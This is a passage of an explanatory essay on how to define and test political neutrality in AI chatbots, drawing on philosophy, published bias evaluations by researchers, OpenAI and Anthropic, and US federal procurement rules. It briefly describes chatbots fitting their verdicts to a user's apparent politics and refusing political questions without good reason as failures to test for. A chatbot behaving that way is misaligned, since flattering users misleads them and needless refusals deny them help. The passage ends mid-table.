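| Process | Whether the answer changes between runs or with the user's apparent politics; whether outsiders can get errors fixed | Procedural, detached, interactive |
| Evaluator | Whether graders apply a stated definition of harm; whether graders with different politics reach the same verdict | Procedural, detached, concordant |

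The text gets its one figure right but is poorly balanced. Readers can't tell from the text alone whether the process that produced it was sound. If the chatbot answers the same question "No" for a user who praises the mayor's policy and "Yes" for a user who criticizes it, it is fitting its verdict to the user, and the accuracy of either reply is partly luck. A sound process can also produce a false answer, for example when the best available study contains an undiscovered mistake.

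The grader may also fail to be objective. A grader who opposes minimum wages may pass the original answer as objective because it seems obviously true to them. To detect this, a tester could give the same grader a reply that makes the opposite omission: "No, the policy helped workers. About 49,000 of them got a raise." A grader who passes the first reply but fails the second for leaving out the losses is applying different standards to the two. Agreement among ten graders helps only if they don't all share the same view of the policy.

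A better answer would give the raises, the lost jobs and the change in total earnings, and explain that the verdict depends on whether gains for many can make up for serious losses to a few. It would be more neutral than the original, and a tester could check every figure in it. It would still reflect values, because its writer has chosen to count low-paid workers' wages but not, for example, what their customers now pay for lunch. A user has good reason to accept that choice if the question was about workers, but not if it was whether the policy was good for the city.

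## Defining political neutrality so that it can be tested

A town council plans to put speed cameras on its main roads. Supporters expect fewer crashes, while opponents dislike the surveillance and suspect that the council wants the money from fines. If a resident asks a chatbot whether the town should install the cameras, the chatbot might recommend them, describe the benefits in more detail than the objections, or refuse to answer. It might also give both cases at equal length and still win more people over to one side. Whether each response is politically neutral depends on the definition, and philosophers, researchers, companies and the US government use different ones.

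### Neutral aims, reasons and effects

Philosophers developed the main distinctions while discussing how governments should treat citizens with different religions and ideas of a good life. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls distinguished neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect. A state with neutral aims does nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine" (a person's overall view of life, such as a religion). A state with neutral effects would not change how many followers each doctrine has. Rawls thought no state could achieve this, because any set of laws makes some ways of life easier to keep up than others.

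In 1989, the philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguished neutral effects from neutral justification, which concerns the state's reasons. Neutral justification allows a policy to help some ways of life more than others, as long as the case for the policy doesn't depend on those ways of life being better. For example, a city that builds a park to improve public health may help runners more than chess players without ranking running above chess.

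An investigator would need different evidence for each kind of neutrality in a chatbot. The developer's instructions to the model are evidence of the developer's aims, and the developer's reasons for those instructions are evidence of justification. Measuring effects requires an experiment. Suppose 1,000 undecided residents read an answer about the cameras, and afterward 600 favor them and 400 oppose them. The answer's effect was not neutral, even if the developer wanted only to inform people.

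*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) argues that leaving users' political views unchanged is a poor goal for a model. In an experiment in early 2024, conversations with several language models made people of all political orientations up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, although nobody had told the models to persuade. A developer could train a model until such shifts disappeared, but the model would then have to hide good arguments from users, or lie to them, whenever the truth might change their minds. Stray therefore judges a shift by its cause. It may be legitimate if better arguments produced it, but not if the model left out important information.

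Joseph Raz wrote in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". An answer that split the undecided residents 520 to 480 would be closer to neutral in effect than one that split them 600 to 400. A tester can make this comparison without having seen a perfectly neutral answer.

### The argument that neutrality is impossible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines political neutrality as not favoring some political viewpoints over others, and argues that nobody can fully achieve it. Its premises are mostly true, but several support a narrower conclusion.

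They point out that neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility. A neutral chatbot therefore can't be neutral between tolerant and intolerant people, but it can still treat supporters and opponents of speed cameras alike. Fisher and colleagues concede that neutral justification may be possible for people who accept such values.

They also argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are political views too. This is a good objection to treating the midpoint as neutral. A chatbot that recommends cameras on half the roads has taken a position, and both sides may reject it. The objection has less force against a chatbot that explains both positions and recommends neither.

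Refusing to answer can also favor a side, because it leaves the stronger side's advantage in place. If the council has mailed a leaflet to every home and its opponents can't afford one, a chatbot that refuses to discuss the cameras does nothing to correct the imbalance. So refusal may not be neutral in effect, even if the developer didn't intend to help the council.

Fisher and colleagues doubt that anyone could verify neutrality, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden. But researchers can estimate an answer's average effect by showing it to a random half of a group, and they can report the uncertainty as a margin of error, as with any other measurement. Intentions are harder to establish, though a developer's published instructions provide some evidence.

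The technical premises are that models learn from slanted text and from people with opinions, and that chance affects each answer. Because of chance, a chatbot that is neutral on average may favor the cameras in half its answers and oppose them in the other half, so that no resident receives a balanced answer. A tester should therefore report how much the answers vary as well as their average. Slanted training data makes neutrality difficult to reach but does not prove that no method could reach it.

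These premises make a strong case against neutrality in every sense at once, but a weaker one against a definition that specifies the sides, the standard and an acceptable margin. Fisher and colleagues themselves, citing Raz, want developers to pursue approximations of neutrality. They add that neutrality has drawbacks, since many users prefer a model that shares their views, and covering every viewpoint could mean including misinformation.

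### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques. Four apply to a single answer, three to a whole AI system and one to all the systems that people use.

| Level | Technique | What happens | A drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
| Answer | Avoidance | The model gives related information without answering | A bare fact can look like an endorsement |
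| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Somebody must decide which views are reasonable |
| Answer | Output transparency | The model labels a slanted answer as slanted | The answer may still influence the user |
| System | Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and political topics alike | The model can't tailor its help |
| System | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's politics | Users may hear only their own views |
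| System | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leanings | The leanings remain |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | People can choose among systems with different slants | Users may face contradictory answers |

Some of these techniques are incompatible. Uniform neutrality requires that:

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

Here M is the model, x is the question, and K and L are two sets of information about the user, such as an address in a liberal area and one in a conservative area. The model should give about the same answer with either set. A chatbot that praised the cameras to supporters and condemned them to opponents would fail this requirement, but it would be a clear example of reflective neutrality. A company that calls its chatbot neutral should therefore say which technique it means.

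The formula for neutrality through diversity can also be satisfied when every model favors the same side. It requires the variance among different models' answers to exceed a threshold, but variance measures only how spread out the answers are. If all the answers supported the cameras, some mildly and others very strongly, the variance could still exceed the threshold.

The right technique may depend on the question. Fisher and colleagues wanted direct answers to questions about how to vote, refusals of harmful requests, and several viewpoints on matters of political opinion. They chose these techniques themselves and call the choices subjective. On the opinion questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave several viewpoints 99.3 percent of the time. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side without labeling it about 21 percent of the time, and Meta's Llama-3.3 did so about 8 percent of the time.

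### Maximum equal approval

In February 2025, Stray proposed letting people on each side of a dispute decide whether an answer is neutral. As many people as possible on each side should say that it fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage should be the same on both sides. Stray calls this maximum equal approval.

To illustrate, suppose that testers show three answers about the cameras to supporters and opponents:

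| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends the cameras and briefly mentions objections | 80% | 40% |
| Makes the best case for each side | 60% | 60% |
| Refuses to discuss the subject | 30% | 30% |

The recommendation and the two-sided answer both average 60 percent approval, so a tester who looked only at averages would miss the recommendation's slant. Testing only for equality would rate the refusal as highly as the two-sided answer. Maximum equal approval selects the two-sided answer because both sides approve of it equally, and at a higher rate than they approve of the refusal.

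Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turned the idea into a formal procedure with two steps:

1. Discard any answer if another one has higher approval on one side and at least equal approval on the other. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier.
2. From the remaining answers, choose the one with the smallest gap |s₁ − s₂|, where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval.

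In the example, step 1 eliminates the refusal. The recommendation passes step 1 but has a gap of 40 points, so the two-sided answer is selected.

When testers have only a few answers to compare, the rule for measuring the gap can determine which one wins. Suppose one answer has 90 percent approval from one side and 60 percent from the other, and a second answer has 55 and 61 percent. Both survive step 1. The second has the smaller gap, but a rule that maximizes the approval of the less satisfied side would choose the first. Stray and colleagues tried both rules on their data and found that the choice made little difference.

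They tested the definition on 20 American issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. They adapted 200 prompts from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral questions to angry ones. Five models answered each prompt in their usual way. GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side. The 7,434 participants each rated four answers without knowing which model had written them. A score of 0 meant strong disagreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", and 1 meant strong agreement.

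| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, usual | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, usual | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT 5.4, usual | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, usual | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, usual | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT 5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. The two sides approved of Grok's usual answers almost equally, but those answers failed step 1 on 19 issues. A test that measured only the gap in approval would have rated Grok's answers and the balanced answers about the same, although both sides liked the balanced answers better.

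Approval was moderate even for the balanced answers. On this scale, 0.5 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing, and 0.75 means agreeing. Some people objected to hearing the other side at all. One opponent of school vouchers wrote, "There are not two sides of this coin". On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 percent lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side.

The wording of the survey question also matters. Stray's original definition concerned whether an answer fairly includes a person's view, and people can agree that it does even if they dislike the answer. On average, when a balanced answer replaced one that took participants' own side, their agreement that the response was fair fell by at most 2 percent, while their approval fell by up to 10 percent.

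### Who counts as a side

Researchers have to define the sides before they can measure each side's approval. Stray and colleagues chose one standard survey question for each issue and sorted participants by their answers. This is more precise than using party labels, because many participants held liberal views on some issues and conservative views on others. But on abortion, for example, the question grouped people who would ban it in all cases with people who would ban it in most. Most of that side could approve of an answer that leaves out the views of people who want a total ban.

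Stray and colleagues suggest finding sides from survey data. For a population of n people and a chosen number of sides k, their method guarantees representation to any group of at least n/k people with similar views. In a town of 1,000 residents with k = 4, a like-minded group of 250 would be guaranteed representation, while a group of 240 might not get it. With k = 5, the threshold would fall to 200 and the smaller group would qualify. Whoever sets k therefore decides who might be left out. The choice of population matters too, since a view that is rare in one country may be common in another.

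This method represents people rather than ideas, so a popular view qualifies even if little evidence supports it. Under Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, which Stray cites as a model, editors instead weigh views by their prominence in reliable sources, so a popular belief that no reliable source supports gets little space.

Counting the sides equally is a further choice. If 900 residents support the cameras and 100 oppose them, equal weighting gives each opponent's approval nine times the influence of each supporter's. Stray and colleagues see this as a protection for minorities. They also discuss the criticism that treating a powerful group and a weak one equally preserves the imbalance between them. They reply that people often dispute which side is more powerful, and that openly favoring one side would drive the other to a different source of information, though they allow for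 exceptions.

### When both sides approve of a falsehood

People can approve of a wrong answer. Suppose crashes in the town fell last year, but residents on both sides believe they rose. A balanced answer that repeats the mistake might win 70 percent approval from each side, while one that corrects it wins 60 percent, so a standard of maximum equal approval would select the false answer.

Stray and colleagues acknowledge that approval is not the same as truth. They limited their study to questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, and excluded purely factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. They also expect each side to check the other, since people tend to object to misleading arguments from their opponents, but they call this a hypothesis for future research.

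That safeguard seems plausible when a false claim helps one side and the other side knows it is false. It can't work when both sides share the mistake, because neither has a reason to object. It may also fail when only specialists could spot the error. A tester who uses maximum equal approval should therefore check the facts first and let people rate only the answers that pass.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

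OpenAI and Anthropic use AI models instead of survey participants to grade answers, which lets them repeat a test on every new model. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with five prompts on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral prompt is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one describes the country as being invaded.

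GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, graded each answer for five kinds of bias. The camera dispute provides an example of each:

| Kind of bias | Example |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | The chatbot puts a resident's "privacy" worries in scare quotes |
| User escalation | A resident calls the fines unfair, and the chatbot calls them legalized robbery |
| Personal political expression | The chatbot says that it would vote for the cameras |
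| Asymmetric coverage | The chatbot lists four benefits and no objections, though the resident didn't ask for one side |
| Political refusal | The chatbot declines to discuss the cameras without a good reason |

The grader also gave each answer an overall score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The worst results for older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than its earlier ones. All the models did well on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and worse on charged ones, especially liberal ones.

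OpenAI also wrote reference answers to illustrate the objectivity it wants, and even these did not score 0. Either the reference answers contain some bias, or the grader penalizes things that OpenAI considers acceptable. Either way, 0 is not a realistic target. A model that scores 0.05 would be close to OpenAI's ideal if the reference answers scored 0.04, for example, but would have five times as much measured bias as the ideal if they scored 0.01.

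The overall score doesn't show which side a model favors. A chatbot that always left out the objections to the cameras could get the same score as one that left out the objections half the time and the benefits the other half. To tell them apart, a tester would have to sort the biased answers by which side they favor.

### Anthropic's paired requests

Anthropic defines its goal as even-handedness, which means giving help of equal depth and quality in response to opposing requests on the same topic. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. A pair might consist of requests for two persuasive essays, one for a Democratic health policy and the other for a Republican one. Other tasks include stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence.

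Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures. Even-handedness is the share of pairs in which both prompts got similarly helpful answers, so a model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score poorly. The opposing-perspectives measure is the share of answers that acknowledged counterarguments, and the refusal rate is the share in which the model declined to help.

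| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Below 31% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Below 31% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9 percent for Llama 4. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5 percent of requests and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3 percent. Anthropic considers the differences in even-handedness among the top four models too small to matter.

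Both Claude models, Grok 4 and Llama 4 were tested with their companies' standing instructions, known as system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini were tested without them. Anthropic's instructions tell Claude to be even-handed, and the company has found that such instructions can noticeably change the result. The test covers mainly American politics and single answers, and counts every topic equally. Anthropic acknowledges that other measures of political bias might give quite different results.

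A higher score for opposing perspectives isn't always better. A student who needs a debate speech against the cameras may not want it to concede half of the argument. Even-handedness suits this request well, because the student on the other team should get equally good help.

The three tests classify the same behavior differently:

| What the chatbot does | Maximum equal approval | OpenAI's test | Anthropic's test |
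|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to discuss the cameras with anyone | Fails if both sides prefer another answer | Counts as bias unless the chatbot has a good reason | Raises the refusal rate |
| Writes a strong one-sided speech for whichever side requests it | Each speech fails if the other side dislikes it | Not asymmetric coverage, since the user requested one side | Passes |
| Says that it favors the cameras | Fails if opponents like it less than a balanced answer | Counts as bias | Depends on whether supporters and opponents get equal help |

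Fisher and colleagues would accept the refusal as an approximation of neutrality. They would also accept the stated opinion as one if the chatbot labeled it as slanted. A company could therefore call its chatbot neutral under one of these definitions while a critic correctly found it biased under another.

### The US government's two principles

A definition has legal consequences when it appears in a contract. On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers the language models that federal agencies buy. In memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), Office of Management and Budget director Russell Vought told agencies how to carry out the order.

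The order has two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and not to slant their answers toward "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

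The government's rationale is that federal agencies need reliable outputs without harmful ideological biases or social agendas, and that such outputs will increase public trust. An agency that uses a chatbot to explain benefits has to serve people of every political view, who would have good reason to complain if the chatbot lectured them.

Part of the second principle prohibits only slant that is introduced "intentionally", so a model that acquired a slant by accident from its training data would not break that part. The exception for judgments that users can find out about resembles the transparency techniques of Fisher and colleagues, because it allows a slant that the developer discloses. Neither the order's principles nor the memorandum defines "ideological dogmas", "neutral" or "objectivity".

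The memorandum relies mainly on documents. Agencies must request a model's acceptable use policy, a summary of its training, risks and test results, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. They may also request the results of bias tests, and Vought gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example. The memorandum doesn't set a passing score, so a vendor whose model got 89 percent on Anthropic's test would not know whether that was good enough. Agencies must still make compliance a condition of payment, so they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

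In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter with the same title as Vought's memorandum, gave the department's contracting officers a clause under which an AI system's default answers may not "systematically favor or disfavor" a party, ideology or viewpoint. The developer's intentions no longer matter, so an accidental slant can be a violation. Contractors must test for bias, using prompt pairs where feasible, and check compliance every year. If they don't fix a violation, the department can withhold payment or stop using parts of the system. The clause doesn't specify how large a difference counts as systematic.

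### The purchasing clause that lost its principles

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use, so the wording of those contracts affects most large AI companies. In March 2026 it released a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which prohibited manipulating responses in favor of "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". The example made the rule more specific but less neutral, because the clause named a cause associated with one side of American politics and none associated with the other. The draft also left out the order's exception for judgments that users prompt or can readily find out about.

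The draft let the government test models with its own benchmarks and keep the questions and methods secret. Secrecy has a legitimate purpose, since a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass, but a contractor that failed could not have checked the definition of bias used to score its model. If the government ended the contract over a violation, the contractor would also have had to pay reasonable costs of shutting the system down.

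*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that GSA published a revised draft on June 17. The draft still required contractors to develop and monitor their models in line with the "unbiased AI principles". Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia criticized the draft.

On August 3, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and three other civil society groups urged GSA to remove the principles. They considered the requirement technically infeasible, poorly defined and open to political misuse (EPIC, 2026). Terms such as "historical accuracy" came with no explanation of how to implement or measure them, so officials could decide for themselves which models complied, and companies might adjust their models to suit the administration in power. The groups warned that this could make the models less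 accurate, contrary to the government's stated aim. They supported the draft's protections for privacy and government data.

GSA then dropped most of the disputed language. At the end of September it issued the clause as a class deviation, a change to its own purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the ban on partisan or ideological judgments is gone. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to make their models prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" in answers to factual questions, and the models must acknowledge uncertainty. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. GSA planned to add it to its main government-wide contracts on November 6, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. A formal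 rulemaking with public comment is still to come.

The clause still leaves some terms undefined. The government may still assess models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time. Contractors must still provide documents about the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although the clause no longer lists those principles. Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026) includes responses from two groups that had objected. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing for bias but says "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks officials could still use the clause to pressure a vendor, but with less scope than before.

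The executive order still applies, so agencies must continue to buy models that follow its principles. A company that sells to several agencies may face the Department of Energy's broad ban on favoring any viewpoint in one contract and GSA's duty of reasonable accuracy in another.

### When giving both sides misstates the evidence

Suppose that 20 sound studies have examined speed cameras on roads like the town's, and 19 of them found fewer crashes. A chatbot tells the resident, "Some studies find that cameras reduce crashes, while others find no effect." The sentence is close to the truth but leaves the impression that researchers are evenly divided. This is false balance, which means presenting positions as equally well supported when they are not.

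An argument for impartial journalism also shows why false balance does harm. A London School of Economics article on media impartiality (LSE, 2018) draws on a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and voters judge independently, the majority of a large group is more likely to be right than any one voter. With 1,001 voters who are each right 51 percent of the time, the majority is right about 74 percent of the time. If each voter is right only 49 percent of the time, the majority is right only about 26 percent of the time. The article objects to one-sided coverage of policy debates because it makes voters less likely to be right and less independent. A falsely balanced report can also make voters less likely to be right, by hiding how strong the evidence is.

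For almost 40 years from 1949, the Fairness Doctrine required licensed American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay on neutrality in the media and AI, reports that critics said neutrality could give fringe views the same airtime as well-supported ones, and that many people believed stations avoided controversial subjects to escape the duty. A chatbot developer under a strict duty of balance might likewise make its chatbot refuse controversial questions, unless the duty also penalized refusals.

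Most of the working definitions try to prevent false balance with a word or phrase that limits which views deserve space. Fisher and colleagues limit pluralism to "reasonable" viewpoints. They admit that people disagree about which views are reasonable, and that their rules for choosing a technique have trouble with questions such as whether human activity causes climate change. OpenAI penalizes one-sided coverage only where several "legitimate" viewpoints exist, and doesn't count factual disagreement with a user as invalidation. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Each company still has to judge which questions meet its condition.

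Anthropic's test protects accuracy less well than its policy does. Its grader checks whether the two answers in a pair offer similarly strong evidence. This works for persuasive essays. But if one prompt is for evidence that cameras reduce crashes and the other is for evidence that they don't, an honest model has 19 studies for the first answer and one for the second. It could lose points for reporting this accurately, or gain them by making the weaker case look stronger. None of the three measures checks accuracy, so a tester would need a separate one.

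Chatbots can also misstate a moral consensus. Fisher and colleagues wanted models to answer directly when asked about the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which include freedom from slavery. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead presented several viewpoints in 68.8 percent of cases and avoided the question in 16.7 percent. GPT-4o answered directly in 64.6 percent. A tester who rewarded pluralism on every topic would have rated Claude's answers more neutral than GPT-4o's.

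A false balance could win under maximum equal approval if both sides preferred it. Opponents of the cameras might approve of the vague sentence about "some studies", and supporters might not know the research well enough to object. Stray and colleagues avoid most such cases by studying questions of value, but many political questions combine values with facts. They respond to the worry about spreading bad ideas by arguing that a view with many followers is no longer fringe, and that excluding those people could turn them against democracy. This is a reason to explain a popular view and answer it, which a chatbot can do without presenting it as well supported.

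The federal rules vary on this point. Under the order's truth-seeking principle, a model should acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory", so it has no duty to invent a controversy where the evidence is clear. The Department of Energy's clause also requires accuracy, but its ban on disfavoring any viewpoint makes no exception for views that the evidence contradicts. An opponent of the cameras could complain that an accurate summary of the 20 studies disfavors the view that cameras don't work, and the clause doesn't specify which duty takes priority. GSA's final wording removes this conflict by dropping the duty of neutrality, though an official who disliked the summary might still call it unsolicited ideological content.

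A tester can reduce the problem by splitting the resident's question in two. Whether cameras prevent crashes is a matter of evidence, and an answer fails if it hides the 19-to-1 result. The tester can't settle the same way whether fewer crashes are worth the surveillance, because that depends on people's values, but can require equally good arguments for both sides or measure both sides' approval of the answer. Some claims, such as the opponents' suspicion that the council mainly wants the money, don't belong entirely to either part. The chatbot can report how much the fines would raise and what the council has said it will do with the money, but people may still interpret the same budget differently.

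## Choosing who judges

Once the town council has defined neutrality, someone has to judge whether the chatbot's answers about speed cameras meet the definition. The council could ask 500 residents, hire a few retired editors, or have another AI model grade the answers against written rules. If the residents call an answer slanted and the editors pass it, both groups may be right. The residents' verdict is evidence of how the answer strikes the people who will read it, while the editors' is evidence of whether it follows their profession's rules. An AI model's verdict shows how that model applies its instructions, and it needs further support before it can replace either group's.

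### Ten thousand Americans rate slant

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had members of the public judge the partisan slant of AI models. They put 30 political questions, such as whether the US should keep the death penalty, to 24 models from eight companies. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans then compared the answers head to head without knowing which model had written them, making 180,126 judgments in total.

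*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also perceived one in models from seven of the eight companies. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, which had the weakest. In one answer that people rated left-leaning, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba recommended abolishing the death penalty because human life is always valuable, and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence.

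The researchers also instructed models to take a neutral stance. The new answers used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often, and Google's answer on the death penalty gave strong arguments for both sides. People perceived less slant in the new answers, especially if they were Republicans, and trusted them more. *AI's Political Architecture* describes a later run of the survey, in which Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of five major models. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers highest for quality.

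### Whether perceived slant is slant

In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, the three researchers said they were assessing how users perceive models, not the companies' motives. Their results are still some evidence that the answers really were slanted. Most of the questions were about values, so no answer key existed, and raters from both parties mostly saw a slant in the same direction. A Democrat's judgment that an answer favors Democrats is also more convincing than a Republican's, because it doesn't serve the Democrat's side.

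But an answer can seem neutral because of its tone. If a chatbot adds that speed cameras are "a complex issue" and then gives the same one-sided facts, some readers may find the new version more balanced. The neutrality instruction changed both the wording and the content of answers, so the survey can't show how much each contributed. Hall acknowledges that people may perceive a false answer as neutral and a true one as slanted.

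Some people may also call an answer biased because they dislike it. Stray and colleagues asked participants to rate answers on approval, bias, fairness, how well they summarized the issue and whether they included the participant's own view. The five ratings were so closely correlated that the researchers think they measure one underlying attitude, an approval that partly depends on ideology. Researchers who ask only about bias may therefore be measuring approval.

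The belief that a chatbot is biased matters even when it is mistaken. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. The conversation persuaded people 28 percent less when a short message warned them that the chatbot was biased against their party. A health department that wants its chatbot to correct false beliefs would need to know about such distrust. The experiment also shows why testers should hide the model's name from raters, as Westwood, Grimmer and Hall did. Otherwise the ratings could reflect the company's reputation.

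### Disagreement that an average hides

Suppose people rate the slant of two answers about the cameras from −1 (against) to +1 (in favor). Everyone gives the first answer 0. Supporters of the cameras give the second −0.5, and an equal number of opponents give it +0.5. Both answers average 0, although every rater thought the second favored the other side.

Researchers who study offensive language ran into this problem earlier. In a 2022 study, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that raters who were more conservative, or who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate text in African American English as toxic. A program trained on the average rating would learn a compromise that depended on who did the rating. In 2023 Lora Aroyo and colleagues released DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations, each rated for safety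 by many people. It keeps the individual ratings along with the raters' age, gender and ethnicity, so that researchers can see who disagreed.

Recent studies of chatbots have started to report disagreement among raters as a finding. Stray and colleagues published approval separately for each side of each issue, so readers can see that liberals' approval of the balanced answer on police funding was 14 percent lower than their approval of an answer that took their side. That drop was larger than the average across all the issues. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, which ranks 27 models by the preferences of more than 20,000 people, reports how consistent the results are across demographic groups. Comparing demographic groups suits a general ranking, but on speed cameras the important division may be between people who want them and people who don't, whatever their age or ethnicity.

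A tester who wants to report each side separately has to recruit enough people from each. If 90 percent of residents support the cameras, a random sample of 400 will include only about 40 opponents. The margin of error for the opponents' approval rate would be about 15 percentage points, compared with 5 for the supporters'. Recruiting 200 people from each side would reduce the opponents' margin to about 7 points.

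Some disagreement among raters is noise. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) found that people struggled to score the bias of individual answers consistently. To separate noise from real differences of opinion, a tester can check whether ratings vary with the raters' own positions and ask some raters to score the same answer again a week later.

### Experts who write the rules

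Most residents can say whether an answer seems fair to them, but few know whether it misdescribes a court ruling or relies on a discredited study. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI answers about the news that relies on experts instead. Forum AI, the company that built the test, has senior journalists, intelligence officials and policymakers write the rules and subject specialists apply them.

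The process has four steps:

1. Interviewers show senior experts real AI answers and ask how they would judge them.
2. Forum AI turns their reasoning into draft rules, which specialists try out on examples. The team revises the rules until the specialists' agreement stops improving.
3. The specialists label a new set of answers independently. A senior expert settles any disagreement.
4. Engineers adjust an AI grader until its verdicts match the experts' labels as closely as they can manage, and then test it on answers it has not seen.

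For neutrality, the experts settled on a flowchart whose first step is to classify the user's prompt, because the same reply can be neutral for one prompt and slanted for another. The types include factual questions and the four below, which are illustrated with examples about the cameras.

| Type of prompt | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | "Write a speech against the cameras" | Do what the user asks; refusing is a failure of neutrality |
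| Loaded | "Why is the council robbing drivers?" | Correct the premise without overcorrecting |
| Normative | "Should the town install cameras?" | Balance the positions without steering the user |
| Open-ended | "What should I make of the cameras?" | Don't use talk of nuance to disguise a one-sided answer |

An answer that passes gets the verdict "approximate neutrality". Forum AI chose the word "approximate" because no set of rules can settle every dispute over what neutrality means, and Wilde and colleagues accept that reasonable people could draw the lines elsewhere. If an answer fails, a second flowchart classifies it as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither.

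Forum AI has described some of its rules but keeps the full flowcharts proprietary. A critic who thinks the flowcharts are too strict about loaded questions, for example, can't check what counts as overcorrecting. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) explains that Forum AI also withholds its test prompts so that developers can't train their models to pass. That reason is weaker for the rules, because training a model to follow good rules would improve it.

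### Measuring agreement with Krippendorff's alpha

If two specialists often reach different verdicts under the same rules, a model's score depends on who reads its answers. Researchers call consistency between judges "reliability". The simplest measure is the share of answers on which two judges agree, but that share can be high by chance. If 95 percent of answers are neutral, two judges who passed every answer without reading it would agree every time.

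Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

For two judges, the observed disagreement is the share of answers they label differently. The expected disagreement is the share that would differ if someone shuffled all their labels at random. It equals 2*ab* ÷ [(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *b* − 1)], where *a* is the number of "neutral" labels and *b* is the number of "not neutral" labels. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than shuffled labels would give.

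Here are two imaginary sets of 100 answers, each labeled by two judges:

| | Set A | Set B |
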